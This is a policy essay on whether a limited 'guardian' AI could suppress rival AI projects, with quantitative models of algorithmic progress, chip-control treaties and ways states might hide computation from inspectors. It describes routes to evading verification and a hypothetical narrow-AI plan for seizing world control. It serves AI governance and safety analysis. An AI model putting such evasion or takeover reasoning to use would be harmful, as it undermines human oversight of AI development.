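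Christiano thinks the world might survive some rivals that nobody stopped. A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* made a similar suggestion. The leading project might, for example, distribute vaccines against engineered viruses or threaten to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people. Whether this would be enough depends on how hard it is to defend against a hostile AI. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the usual difficulty as a "many-to-one" problem, in which a defender has to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one success. A guardian can miss a few projects if defence works despite this problem, but otherwise it has to stop every one.

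### The arithmetic of "every"

Suppose 200 projects would each produce a catastrophic AI if left alone, which is only one project a year over the 200 years Goertzel gives his guardian. If the guardian stops each project with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it stops all of them is *p*²⁰⁰.

| Chance of stopping each project | Chance of stopping all 200 |
|---|---|
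| 0.99 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 82% |
| 0.9995 | 90% |

A guardian that stops 99 in every 100 rival projects will probably still let at least one through. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, it can miss only about one project in 1,900. The guardian must succeed at four steps to stop each project, so if the steps are equally reliable and fail independently, each can fail only about once in 7,600 times.

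The guardian need not be brilliant, because it may get several chances to catch the same project. Suppose it misses one project in ten each time it looks, but looks four times before the project becomes dangerous. If the looks are independent, it misses only one project in 10,000, and its chance of stopping all 200 rises to 98 per cent. Repeated checks with varied sensors can therefore partly make up for limited intelligence. But the looks are not independent if they all rely on the same faulty satellite, or if the guardian misunderstands the same training method each time.

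Correlation between the guardian's failures can improve its odds of stopping every rival, provided that each project's own chance of escape stays the same. Imagine a 1 per cent chance that the guardian has a blind spot that every rival will exploit, and that it otherwise catches everyone. Each project still has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, but the chance of stopping all 200 is now 99 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if the failures were independent. The blind spot would let all 200 projects through, but even one escape may be fatal.

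The guardian's chance of stopping each rival may not stay the same if rivals learn from one another. Suppose the guardian stops each of the first 100 projects with probability 0.999. Then somebody publishes a good way to hide a data centre, and the probability drops to 0.95 for each of the remaining 100. The chance of stopping all 200 is then about 0.5 per cent. The guardian can also learn from failed attempts, so the outcome depends heavily on which side learns faster.

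Deterrence helps by reducing the number of attempts. Scher guesses that, if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, and it describes effort, not the number of projects. If the number of projects fell from 200 to 20, a guardian that stops each with probability 0.99 would have an 82 per cent chance of stopping them all. A guardian with a tenth of that failure rate would have about the same chance against the original 200.

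The 20 rivals that remain would be harder to stop than average, because a law is more likely to deter an academic with a few chips than a government with a secret data centre and a competent security service. If the guardian could stop each of them with probability only 0.95, its chance of stopping all 20 would be 36 per cent. That is better than 13 per cent, but the guardian now needs enough ability to defeat the most determined and best-equipped rivals.

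A guardian could also catch more dangerous projects by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then attack more innocent ones. If it examined 100,000 harmless sites a year and wrongly condemned one in a thousand, it would shut down 100 of them. One of Critch's readers pointed out that some pulse weapons would in practice be missiles, so a false alarm could mean firing one into another country. More force would make such a mistake worse. The guardian needs better evidence or better judgement to miss fewer dangerous projects without attacking more harmless ones.

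## How long does a guardian of fixed ability keep its lead?

A rival project can overtake a fixed guardian without buying more chips, as the earlier example with invented numbers showed. How soon this happens depends on how fast real algorithms improve.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify a standard set of pictures with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The saving came from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Such progress has an access effect, which lets people with less money reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets people with the same money reach a higher level. Large developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they normally stay ahead even as others reach the large developers' earlier level.

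A guardian of fixed ability gives up the performance effect, while its rivals benefit from both the performance and access effects. Its lead lasts only until the access effect lets a rival reach the guardian's level.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to train a system of a given ability each year. At 3x a year, a system that needs 900 chips to train today will need 300 next year and 100 the year after.

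The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger training runs. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The figure describes past progress and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

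A researcher who co-wrote the paper has since become fairly critical of it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he admits that the model assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They assumed that

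*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the computation used to train it and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that developers had trained with the same methods. They had enough data for only three families of four models each, all from Meta's LLaMA series. On average *k* was 0.168, while *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. With so few models, the answer depends heavily on which family one trusts. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4x and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x, and the whole range runs from 1x, which means no progress at all, to 50x.

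MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For several levels on an index of AI capability, it plots the least computation anyone had used to reach that level by each date, then fits a line to the points. Between 2023 and 2025, the median line fell by 16x a year and a weighted average of the lines fell by about 60x. Some of the lines are not believable, including one that falls by 30,000x a year. One critic in the comments suspected that two unusually inefficient models had produced the result, but withdrew the claim when a recalculation without them gave a weighted average of 44x and the same median. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but agreed that 3x was too low. The post's overall guess is 20x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x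 to 200x.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly people learn to repeat an existing achievement with less computation. The *Rosetta Stone* paper focused more on how far better methods push the best models forward. Catching up is usually easier, because followers know the achievement is possible and can often train their model on a stronger model's output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computation. MIRI counted distilled models, while the *Rosetta Stone* paper's main estimate left them out.

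MIRI's figures look relevant to a rival that can train on a fixed guardian's output, because that rival is catching up. If the guardian blocks such training, which it could, its rivals lose the best available model to learn from. Their rate is then probably closer to the *Rosetta Stone* figure, or below it.

More recent estimates still differ. Epoch AI's best guess, which it treats as tentative, is 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 2x to 6x. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3x to 60x, but that range draws on the estimates above and adds no independent evidence.

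### The time to parity

Suppose the guardian's ability never changes. A rival has a fraction *f* of the computation that went into the guardian, both sides start with equally good methods, and the rival's methods improve by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the rival's effective compute is *f* × *g*^*t* times the guardian's. The two are equal when that product reaches 1, which happens at

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*),

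where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the result in years.

| Yearly gain | Rival has 1/100 of the compute | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 10x | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 16x | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

If the guardian's builders trained it on a million H100 chips, a rival with a thousand of them would match it in 1.7 to 6.3 years. A thousand chips would fit in a site far too small for satellites to detect reliably.

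Goertzel wants his guardian to last 200 years, though he calls the number "somewhat arbitrary". If a rival's computation triples every year, the guardian would have to start with about 10⁹⁵ times as much to stay ahead that long, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even to stay ahead for 20 years, it would have to start with 3.5 billion times as much.

A bigger initial advantage extends the lead surprisingly little, because the lead grows only with the logarithm of *f*. Ten times more hardware gives the guardian 2.1 extra years if the rival's methods improve 3x a year, and about seven extra months if they improve 60x a year. The rate of progress matters far more. For a thousandfold advantage to last 200 years, the rival's methods could improve by only about 3.5 per cent a year.

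### What happens when nobody suppresses research

No guardian exists today, and capabilities spread quickly. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, up from three months in an earlier estimate. The lag may be longer for the skills that matter most to a guardian. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on public and private tests, also finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

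On any of these figures, if a guardian's ability stayed at today's frontier, an equally capable model would probably be free to download within about a year. This is faster than anything in the table because developers of open models trail the frontier by less than a thousandfold in compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute at the frontier grows about 10x a year. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to only about a twofold difference in effective compute.

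A guardian would presumably stop such releases, but it could not recall models that people had already downloaded or make researchers forget published methods. Even its most isolated rival would therefore start from whatever was public on the day the guardian took charge.

### How far could suppression slow a rival?

Scher speculated that a criminal ban might cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If a guardian achieves the same cut, and the rate of progress, measured as ln(*g*), falls in proportion, then a rate of 6x a year becomes about 1.2x at a tenth of the effort. A rival with a thousandth of the guardian's computation then needs 39 years to reach parity instead of 3.9. At a hundredth of the effort it needs 386 years, which is longer than Goertzel's two centuries.

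Progress would probably fall by less than research effort does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an economic model of research in which people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so losing nine in ten researchers reduces progress by less than nine tenths. For example, if progress varied with the square root of effort, rivals would catch up with the guardian in 12 years at a tenth of the effort and in 39 years at a hundredth.

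Isolation would slow a secret project further. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 17 innovations in the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 and found that its developer had invented only five. Developers tend to cite their own work, so the real share may be lower. If a project had to rely on its own ideas for all future progress, and these supplied five seventeenths of the usual gain, progress would slow from 6x a year to 1.7x and parity would take 13 years. A small project might do worse than DeepSeek. Barnett also notes that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

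AI systems that do research could undo much of this, because a secret project would no longer need to recruit famous people. Tadepalli models whether such systems could make progress accelerate even if nobody added chips or human researchers. For that to happen, they must become able to do more kinds of research task and produce more research from each unit of computation. Both improvements are fast enough in 49 per cent of his simulations. He leaves out delays from a shortage of computation for training and experiments. These would be severe for a rival with few chips, which could also run only a few automated researchers at first. Still, if the yearly gain rose from 6x to 60x after two years, the rival would reach parity in 2.8 years instead of 3.9.

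Complete suppression would also conflict with Goertzel's plan for the end of the guardian's term. One commenter on Goertzel's essay pointed out that the more intelligent AI meant to replace the guardian would be a threatening technology, and that somebody would have to research and prototype it. The guardian could confine this work to a few closed laboratories, but the people there would learn how to build something better than the guardian, and a single leak could give a rival decades of progress at once.

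### Do better methods help a small project?

The formula assumes that better methods help small and large projects equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing important innovations from small language models and measuring how much more computation the models then needed to perform as well. Even after adding gains from other studies, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement at small scale between 2012 and 2023, while an earlier estimate put the overall improvement at 22,000-fold. At larger scales, most of the gain they could explain came from methods that help more as computation grows, above all the transformer, the design behind current language models.

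A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5x a year. At that rate, the rival with a thousandth of the guardian's computation would need more than 16 years to catch up.

A thousand H100s do not count as small in this sense. They can perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second, while the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations for a whole training run, and the results were extrapolated from there to 10²³. At a third of full speed, a thousand chips would pass 10²³ operations in less than four days. The rival would therefore get most of the large-scale gains that developers have already had, so the finding is reassuring mainly when a guardian's rivals have only a handful of chips.

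Future methods might still work only on computers larger than the rival's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once computation stops growing. It also suggests that developers may have found methods that suit enormous computers because those were the computers they had. That explanation is less comforting, because a rival with few chips would look for different methods.

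Researchers also need computation for experiments. Scher's figure that about half of the innovations in two leading models needed less than eight H100s comes from Barnett's 2025 paper, which covers 36 innovations. If a rival could discover only that half, and all the innovations were equally valuable, 6x a year would fall to about 2.4x and parity would take 7.7 years. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount grew about 2.5x a year, and Barnett projects that the typical project could use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. He counts only published experiments, so the true requirement could be much higher once failures are included, but researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully.

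*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a combined gain of up to 3.5x from methods that worked at every scale it tested. Hardware limits would therefore slow a small rival but not stop it.

### Could the improvements run out?

Producing a system as capable as the guardian must take some minimum amount of computation. If rivals approach that minimum, their progress will slow, and a guardian with a large enough advantage will stay ahead permanently.

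*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) found a similar pattern in older parts of computer science. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 per cent of the known algorithm families. The rate fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as good as they could be and the easy discoveries had been made. AI researchers have used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicate text from training data, which works only once.

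Suppose a rival's methods improve 6x in the first year, and ln(*g*), the logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, shrinks by a fifth each year. The total improvement then approaches a limit of 6⁵, or about 7,800-fold. A guardian with a thousandfold advantage in computation would lose its lead after 6.6 years, while one with a ten-thousandfold advantage would never lose it. Nobody knows where the real limit lies, and the recent estimates give no sign that AI developers are close to it.

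### Does parity mean defeat?

When a rival's AI becomes as capable as the guardian, the guardian still has a thousand times as many chips for running copies of itself, as well as the robots and the cameras. If the rival needs *k* times the guardian's effective compute to win, it takes ln(*k*/*f*) / ln(*g*) years to get there. At 6x a year, the 3.9 years becomes 5.1 if *k* = 10 and only 7.7 if *k* = 1,000.

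A rival could also succeed with less effective compute than the guardian has. Pilz and colleagues warn that fields such as biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, even against a defender with better AI. If a rival needed only a tenth of the guardian's effective compute to create an unstoppable virus, it would have enough in 2.6 years.

### Could more hardware keep the guardian ahead?

The guardian's builders might keep its algorithms fixed and give it more chips. If its computation grows by a factor *h* each year while the rival's stays constant, the rival catches up after ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*/*h*) years. When *h* is at least as large as *g*, the rival never catches up.

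*From AGI to ASI* reports that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5x a year and investment in hardware about 2.5x. Together they have allowed the largest training runs to grow about 4x a year over the last decade. The table shows how long a guardian's thousandfold advantage would last at these rates.

| Rival's yearly gain from better methods | Guardian's hardware stays fixed | Guardian's hardware grows 4x a year |
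|---|---|---|
| 3x | 6.3 years | Never reaches parity |
| 6x | 3.9 years | 17 years |
| 10x | 3.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 16x | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 60x | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

More hardware would help a lot if algorithms improve slowly, but nobody could afford to keep adding it for long. If investment grew 2.5x a year, the guardian's builders would be spending about 9,500 times as much after ten years. Cheaper chips alone would increase the guardian's hardware advantage by 1.5x a year, and only if its rivals couldn't buy them too.

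Whether such a guardian is still capped depends on the kind of cap. The extra chips break a level cap if they raise the guardian's overall ability past the limit, no matter who installs them. A growth cap that forbids self-improvement might allow them, since the guardian doesn't redesign anything. Goertzel's version inhibits rapid changes to general intelligence, and a fourfold increase in effective compute every year seems rapid.

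The builders could use the chips to run more copies of the same model, which would at least mean that each copy had already been tested. But a rival's model might eventually do things that no number of copies could. To keep up, the builders would have to train a larger model with the old method, and Pilz and colleagues note that new capabilities can emerge abruptly as performance improves. The larger model would need fresh tests before anyone trusted it with the robots, and at 4x a year the builders would face that decision again every few months.

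## Can control of chips and data centres replace a smarter guardian?

A guardian keeps its lead longer if its rivals have less computing power. Governments could therefore try to control the world's AI chips instead of building a more capable guardian. If the controls worked well enough, human inspectors might do most of the guardian's job, because counting chips takes much less intelligence than working out what their owners are planning.

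### Why chips are a chokepoint

A hundred thousand chips are much harder to move abroad than an algorithm, which anyone can send in seconds. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to produce. The chips also need a lot of electricity and cooling, which makes big sites hard to hide.

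Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so a worldwide limit would need Chinese cooperation as well as Taiwanese, Dutch and American.

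### How would inspectors enforce a limit?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has published an unusually detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Enforcement would work roughly as follows.

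1. *Register the chips.* Within 120 days, each country lists every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It gives the location, type and number of the chips, and updates the list at least every 90 days.
2. *Track new chips.* Monitors follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they cannot monitor has to stop production.
3. *Inspect the sites.* Inspectors have continuous access to the registered clusters. Owners may keep their chips, but some must move small clusters into larger data centres.
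4. *Check what the chips are doing.* Inspectors use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work that the operator has declared. If they still can't tell what a cluster is doing, the operator must switch it off.
5. *Approve training runs.* Before a medium-sized run, the operator submits the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. The treaty bans larger runs.
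6. *Respond to violations.* The coalition can order a pause in a declared run. Against a government that persists, it starts with diplomacy and sanctions and may go on to disrupt the project by other means.

Chips are easier to check because training a model differs physically from running one. With the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let a company keep offering its chatbot but make it very hard to train a new model.

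Training also makes a data centre's power use follow a regular pattern, because the chips repeat the same cycle of work many times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes software that looks for this pattern using only a power meter outside the chips. It caught most hidden training runs within a day, even when the operator tried to disguise them. The strongest disguise still escaped detection after a day about one time in seven, but training an equally good model that way took 93 per cent more computation. The detector is ordinary statistical software rather than a superhuman guardian, but somebody has to know where the data centre is and attach a meter.

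### Aguirre's caps and the MIRI draft

Aguirre and the MIRI team both want to prevent superintelligence by limiting computation, but they draw the line in very different places.

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bans training above | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for further training of an older model |
| Requires reports or approval above | 10²⁵ operations | 10²² operations |
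| Limits the running of an AI to | 10²⁰ operations a second | No fixed speed, but inspectors check the use |
| Controls clusters from | About 1,000 H100s | Just over 16 H100s |
| Deals with existing chips by | Updating their software, then phasing in more secure hardware | Finding them and monitoring them at declared sites |
| Treats research on better algorithms by | Imposing no general ban | Banning or monitoring work that advances towards superintelligence |

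Aguirre's training limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. When he proposed it, nobody had trained a system that large, so developers could have kept training larger systems for a while. The MIRI limit was slightly below the frontier of its day, since training DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system and they wanted a margin for better algorithms.

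Aguirre concedes that a compute limit probably won't prevent a human-level AI capable of serious harm unless the limit is quite low. He relies on other measures for that, including licences and strict legal liability for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. His caps are mainly meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. A rival that stayed under them might still defeat a guardian that was only slightly superhuman.

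The two plans also differ in how much they rely on the hardware. Aguirre would have the chips enforce the limit. A chip could block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working unless a remote "governor" regularly renewed its licence. The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message, because no signal travels faster than light. Aguirre says current chips have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues think owners could get round today's security. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that would resist a capable state, and they want inspectors in data centres until then.

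Both could be right about different opponents. Aguirre's plan begins with American companies that want to keep buying chips and so have little reason to tamper with them, but a government secretly building a superintelligence has a strong reason to do so.

Aguirre's accounting closes one loophole by adding a large model's computation to the total for any small model trained on its output. The MIRI draft appears to count only the training run itself, so a developer could start from a powerful older model and stay below the threshold for approval. But applying Aguirre's rule would be harder than checking a meter, because inspectors would have to know where the training data came from.

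### How much computing could a state hide?

Whether a hidden site matters depends on its size and on which limit its operators are trying to break. The table shows what an observer would see at each site, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long the site would need to reach each of the two training limits. The times assume, as the MIRI draft does, that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and they ignore any efficiency lost in larger clusters.

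| H100s | What might give the site away | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Its size and power use | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Very little, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

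The evidence that satellites can find 10,000 chips comes from a single test, in which a program that classified buildings in satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Their rough upper bound for the largest hidden cluster is about a million chips, the number they think would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records.

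A state could also divide its chips among several sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts. Twenty such clusters would contain 100,000 chips, but none would be large enough for satellites to identify reliably. If the clusters could train one model together without losing much speed, they would pass Aguirre's limit in about four months.

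Koopmanschap and Barten estimate which sites an inspector could find, but not how long the search would take. The MIRI team expects agencies to locate large data centres within days or weeks, though this applies mostly to sites whose owners aren't hiding them. For a concealed site, the time inspectors have before it starts operating may matter most. As an invented example, suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding a site of 100,000 chips in any given year. The site has an 80 per cent chance of passing 10²⁷ operations before they find it if they start looking when training starts, but only a 20 per cent chance if they can also look during two years of construction.

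*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but only at great expense. Satellites would be much more likely to detect the cable-laying ships and fabrication yards than the finished site, though maintenance might later reveal it.

A cluster of 5,000 chips would exceed the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, which leaves almost no time to respond once training has begun. Inspectors would have to find the chips beforehand, or rely on the margin between the limit and whatever amount of computation is dangerous.

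### How do the controls leak?

Chips that people have already bought are the most immediate problem. Aguirre wants to bring existing hardware under control through software updates, but an owner with something to hide can refuse to install them. Scher and colleagues consider it insufficient to track only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones. The danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the world total. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a secret stockpile will gradually wear out if its owner can't add new ones.

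Training across many sites makes the stockpile harder to find. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so a state could in principle spread 100,000 chips across 6,250 such groups. Using them together would violate the treaty, but inspectors would have to detect the connection. The draft therefore bans research into training methods that work well across scattered sites, though this ban would be hard to enforce.

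Better algorithms make any fixed limit less useful. Aguirre acknowledges this and would let an international agency lower his limits. If algorithms improved 3x a year, the agency would have to lower a limit of 10²⁷ operations to 10²² within ten and a half years to hold capability constant. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so the agency would end up regulating very small clusters.

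The rules also have to cover models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. The MIRI draft restricts further training of these models but lets people run them, because in August 2025 they did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building a superintelligence. That may change, and Scher and colleagues warn that once an AI can automate much of AI development, governments will have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which requires more invasive measures. Aguirre's speed limit applies to running a model, but it allows as much computation as 100,000 H100s provide, which would support a great many automated researchers.

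### Chip controls and talks in late 2026

Governments have some experience controlling chips. By 2025 the United States had restricted exports of AI chips and chip-making machines to dozens of countries. These rules affect who can buy the hardware, but they do not limit the size of a training run in the United States or give China any way to check one.

The United States and China are now talking about AI, but on a much smaller scale than either proposal requires. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, the next in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two official statements don't mention a limit on computation. The agreement was part of a wider bargain that included, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*,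 a two-month extension of the countries' trade truce beyond 10 November.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the AI dialogue between the US and China had begun. He expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also described the incident channel, but the report does not mention talks about chip registers or training limits.

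Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the governments to notify each other of incidents, not to agree on comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

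An incident channel helps after an AI has done something alarming, while a compute limit is meant to stop anyone from training that AI. Still, Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding restrictions later, so the talks could be an early step towards their treaty. They say the political will for the full treaty does not yet exist.

### What would be left for the guardian?

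Of the guardian's four tasks (finding a project, recognising the danger, deciding in time and stopping it), compute control changes recognition the most. Under a compute limit, an inspector asks how many operations a project will use, instead of having to judge whether its ideas could lead to superintelligence. That doesn't require a system smarter than people, and neither do several other parts of the work. Ordinary software can check the meter readings and compare serial numbers with the register. Human analysts can find most large sites that nobody has concealed, and a technician can turn off the power at a declared site in a cooperative country.

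Neither proposal monitors clusters of fewer than eight H100s, which are enough for many algorithmic innovations. The MIRI treaty would therefore restrict the research itself, with verification measures that include interviewing researchers, checking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. The top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and the MIRI team reports a common belief that a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Investigators could plausibly track that many people. It would be harder to decide whether a new idea was dangerous, and harder still to track automated researchers running on private computers.

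Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying research restrictions. A guardian that was very good at reading code and scientific papers could make some of them work better, but only where it had access to the code and papers.

Compute control doesn't settle who makes the decisions, either. The MIRI treaty gives the United States and China each a veto over the technical body that runs the system. The body's director can lower a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries accept it. Inspectors can make cheating easier to detect, but they can't force a nuclear power to stop. If China or the United States broke the treaty, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and its willingness to apply pressure.

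A state could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. Scher and colleagues note that destroying the chips and chip factories would make such a breach much slower, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips under supervision so that people can keep using existing AI.

Chip controls would extend a guardian's lead if it had one. Suppose the builders trained the guardian on a million H100s and the controls limited every secret rival to 16. If algorithms improved 3x a year, a rival would need about 10 years to catch up, instead of 6.3 with a thousand chips. If they improved 6x a year, it would need 6.2 years instead of 3.9. Cutting the rival's hardware sixty-fold would therefore delay it by two to four years.

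The guardian would need permission to exceed the limits that protected it from rivals. A million H100s can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, ten times Aguirre's limit on running an AI. If the guardian obeyed the same limits as everyone else, its hardware would give it no advantage over a rival at the limit. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for activities that its technical body considers safe, but China and the United States would both have to accept an exception for a machine designed to overpower every other AI. If they trusted each other enough to agree on that, they could probably run a good inspection system without the guardian.

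### Must all progress stop?

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that restraint by the leading AI projects would only delay catastrophe unless computer hardware and software both stopped improving worldwide. If he is right, chip control alone cannot replace a guardian, because people would keep improving the software.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research for much the same reason. They would also ban the design of more efficient AI chips, partly because such chips use less electricity for the same work and are easier to hide.

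But progress doesn't have to stop completely if the restrictions only have to last a few decades. The table shows how long a hidden rival would take to build a dangerous AI if it starts with a thousandth of the computation it needs. Its algorithms normally improve 3x a year, and its budget buys 1.5x as much computation each year.

| Restriction | Years until the rival is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
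| Hardware progress stops | 6.3 |
| Software progress stops | 17 |
| Both slow to a tenth of their normal rate | 46 |
| Both stop | Never |

On these assumptions, stopping only hardware progress achieves little, because software improves faster. Severely slowing both hardware and software gives people 46 years to learn how to build a safe AI, which might be enough. But 46 years would not be enough for a guardian with a 200-year term, so Yudkowsky's strict condition becomes more plausible the longer the restrictions have to last.

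His demand that progress stop everywhere is easier to support. The MIRI team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would reach the current frontier in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A slowdown is also more vulnerable to a single discovery than the table suggests. The transformer cut the computation needed for a given performance by an estimated factor of 7.2. At the normal rates, another discovery of that size would bring the danger forward by about 16 months. If progress had slowed to a tenth of those rates, the same discovery would remove 13 of the 46 years at once. A small group might make such a discovery without using enough chips for any inspector to notice.

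## Could a guardian be superhuman at detection and limited elsewhere?

Chip controls would not catch a small group with a very good idea and few chips. To find such a group, a guardian would need great skill at reading code, scientific papers and human behaviour. A scope cap might allow it that skill and little else, so it could find a rival project but couldn't plan a takeover.

### Turchin's Narrow AI Nanny

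Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* describes a guardian with no general intelligence. He assumes that nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe. Ordinary engineering standards would then forbid building AGI, but no authority can enforce such a ban worldwide. Turchin also thinks humanity needs powerful AI to prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, so he concludes that AGI must "exist and non-exist simultaneously".

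He considers three ways to build only part of an AI. Its builders could leave out agency by making the AI an extension of a human mind. They could leave out the artificial element by copying a human brain into a computer. Or they could leave out general intelligence, the option the paper explores. That guardian would solve problems by drawing on a great deal of data and other resources rather than by being clever.

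The plan has four steps.

1. A state uses narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to take over the world, and knows that it has done so.
2. It takes over.
3. It creates an "AI police", a worldwide surveillance system that looks for unauthorised AI research and for biological and nuclear dangers.
4. It bans advanced AI research, or lets it advance slowly along some safe path.

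Turchin says this is what a hypothetical "rational" agent would do, and explicitly does not recommend it. He much prefers a United Nations committee on global risks, though he thinks the committee would need an AI police too. He expects the secret service of a nuclear superpower to build such a system first, because it has money, sensors and data, and can read everyone else's research without publishing its own.

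The AI police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots. It would have monitoring tools in every research centre capable of dangerous work and would watch for early signs of trouble. Turchin worries that a centralised system often has a blind spot at its own centre, which is a serious problem here because the people who run the AI police would be very well placed to run a rival project.

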